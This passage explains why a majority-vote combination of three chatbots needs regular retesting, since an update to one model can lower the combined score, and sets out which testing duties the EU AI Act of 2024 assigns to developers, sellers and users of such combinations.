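A test result applies to the versions tested, and a combination of three models can change whenever any one of them does. An update that improves one model can even make the combination worse. Suppose an updated model B now gets questions 6 and 10 right but question 5 wrong. Its own score rises from six to seven, but the majority vote's score falls from six to five. The majority is now wrong on question 5 because only A still answers it correctly. B's new correct answers don't change the vote, since A and C were already right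 on question 6 and they outvote B on question 10.

The charity should therefore keep a small set of questions and rerun them regularly and after any announced update. These questions should be separate from the final test set, so that the charity doesn't end up adjusting the combination to suit the test. A clear change in the results is a reason to repeat the full comparison, including the baselines, since the best single member may have changed too.

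Developers test their own models, and companies that sell combinations may test their products, but usually nobody tests the particular set of chatbots a user has put together. Testing each model separately can miss what the models do together.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats a model as a component that becomes an AI system only with further parts, such as a user interface. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to document their testing. If the Act classes a model as posing systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

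The Act's strictest testing requirements for systems apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A company that sells a combination for such a use under its own name has to test the whole product. A tool that writes market overviews would normally not count as high-risk.

The charity's three chatbots are separate systems from different suppliers, and no supplier is responsible for how the advisers combine them. The Act places some duties on organizations that use AI systems, but it exempts people who use them for personal, non-professional purposes. So when a tenant compares three chatbots at home, no one has a duty to test the combination.
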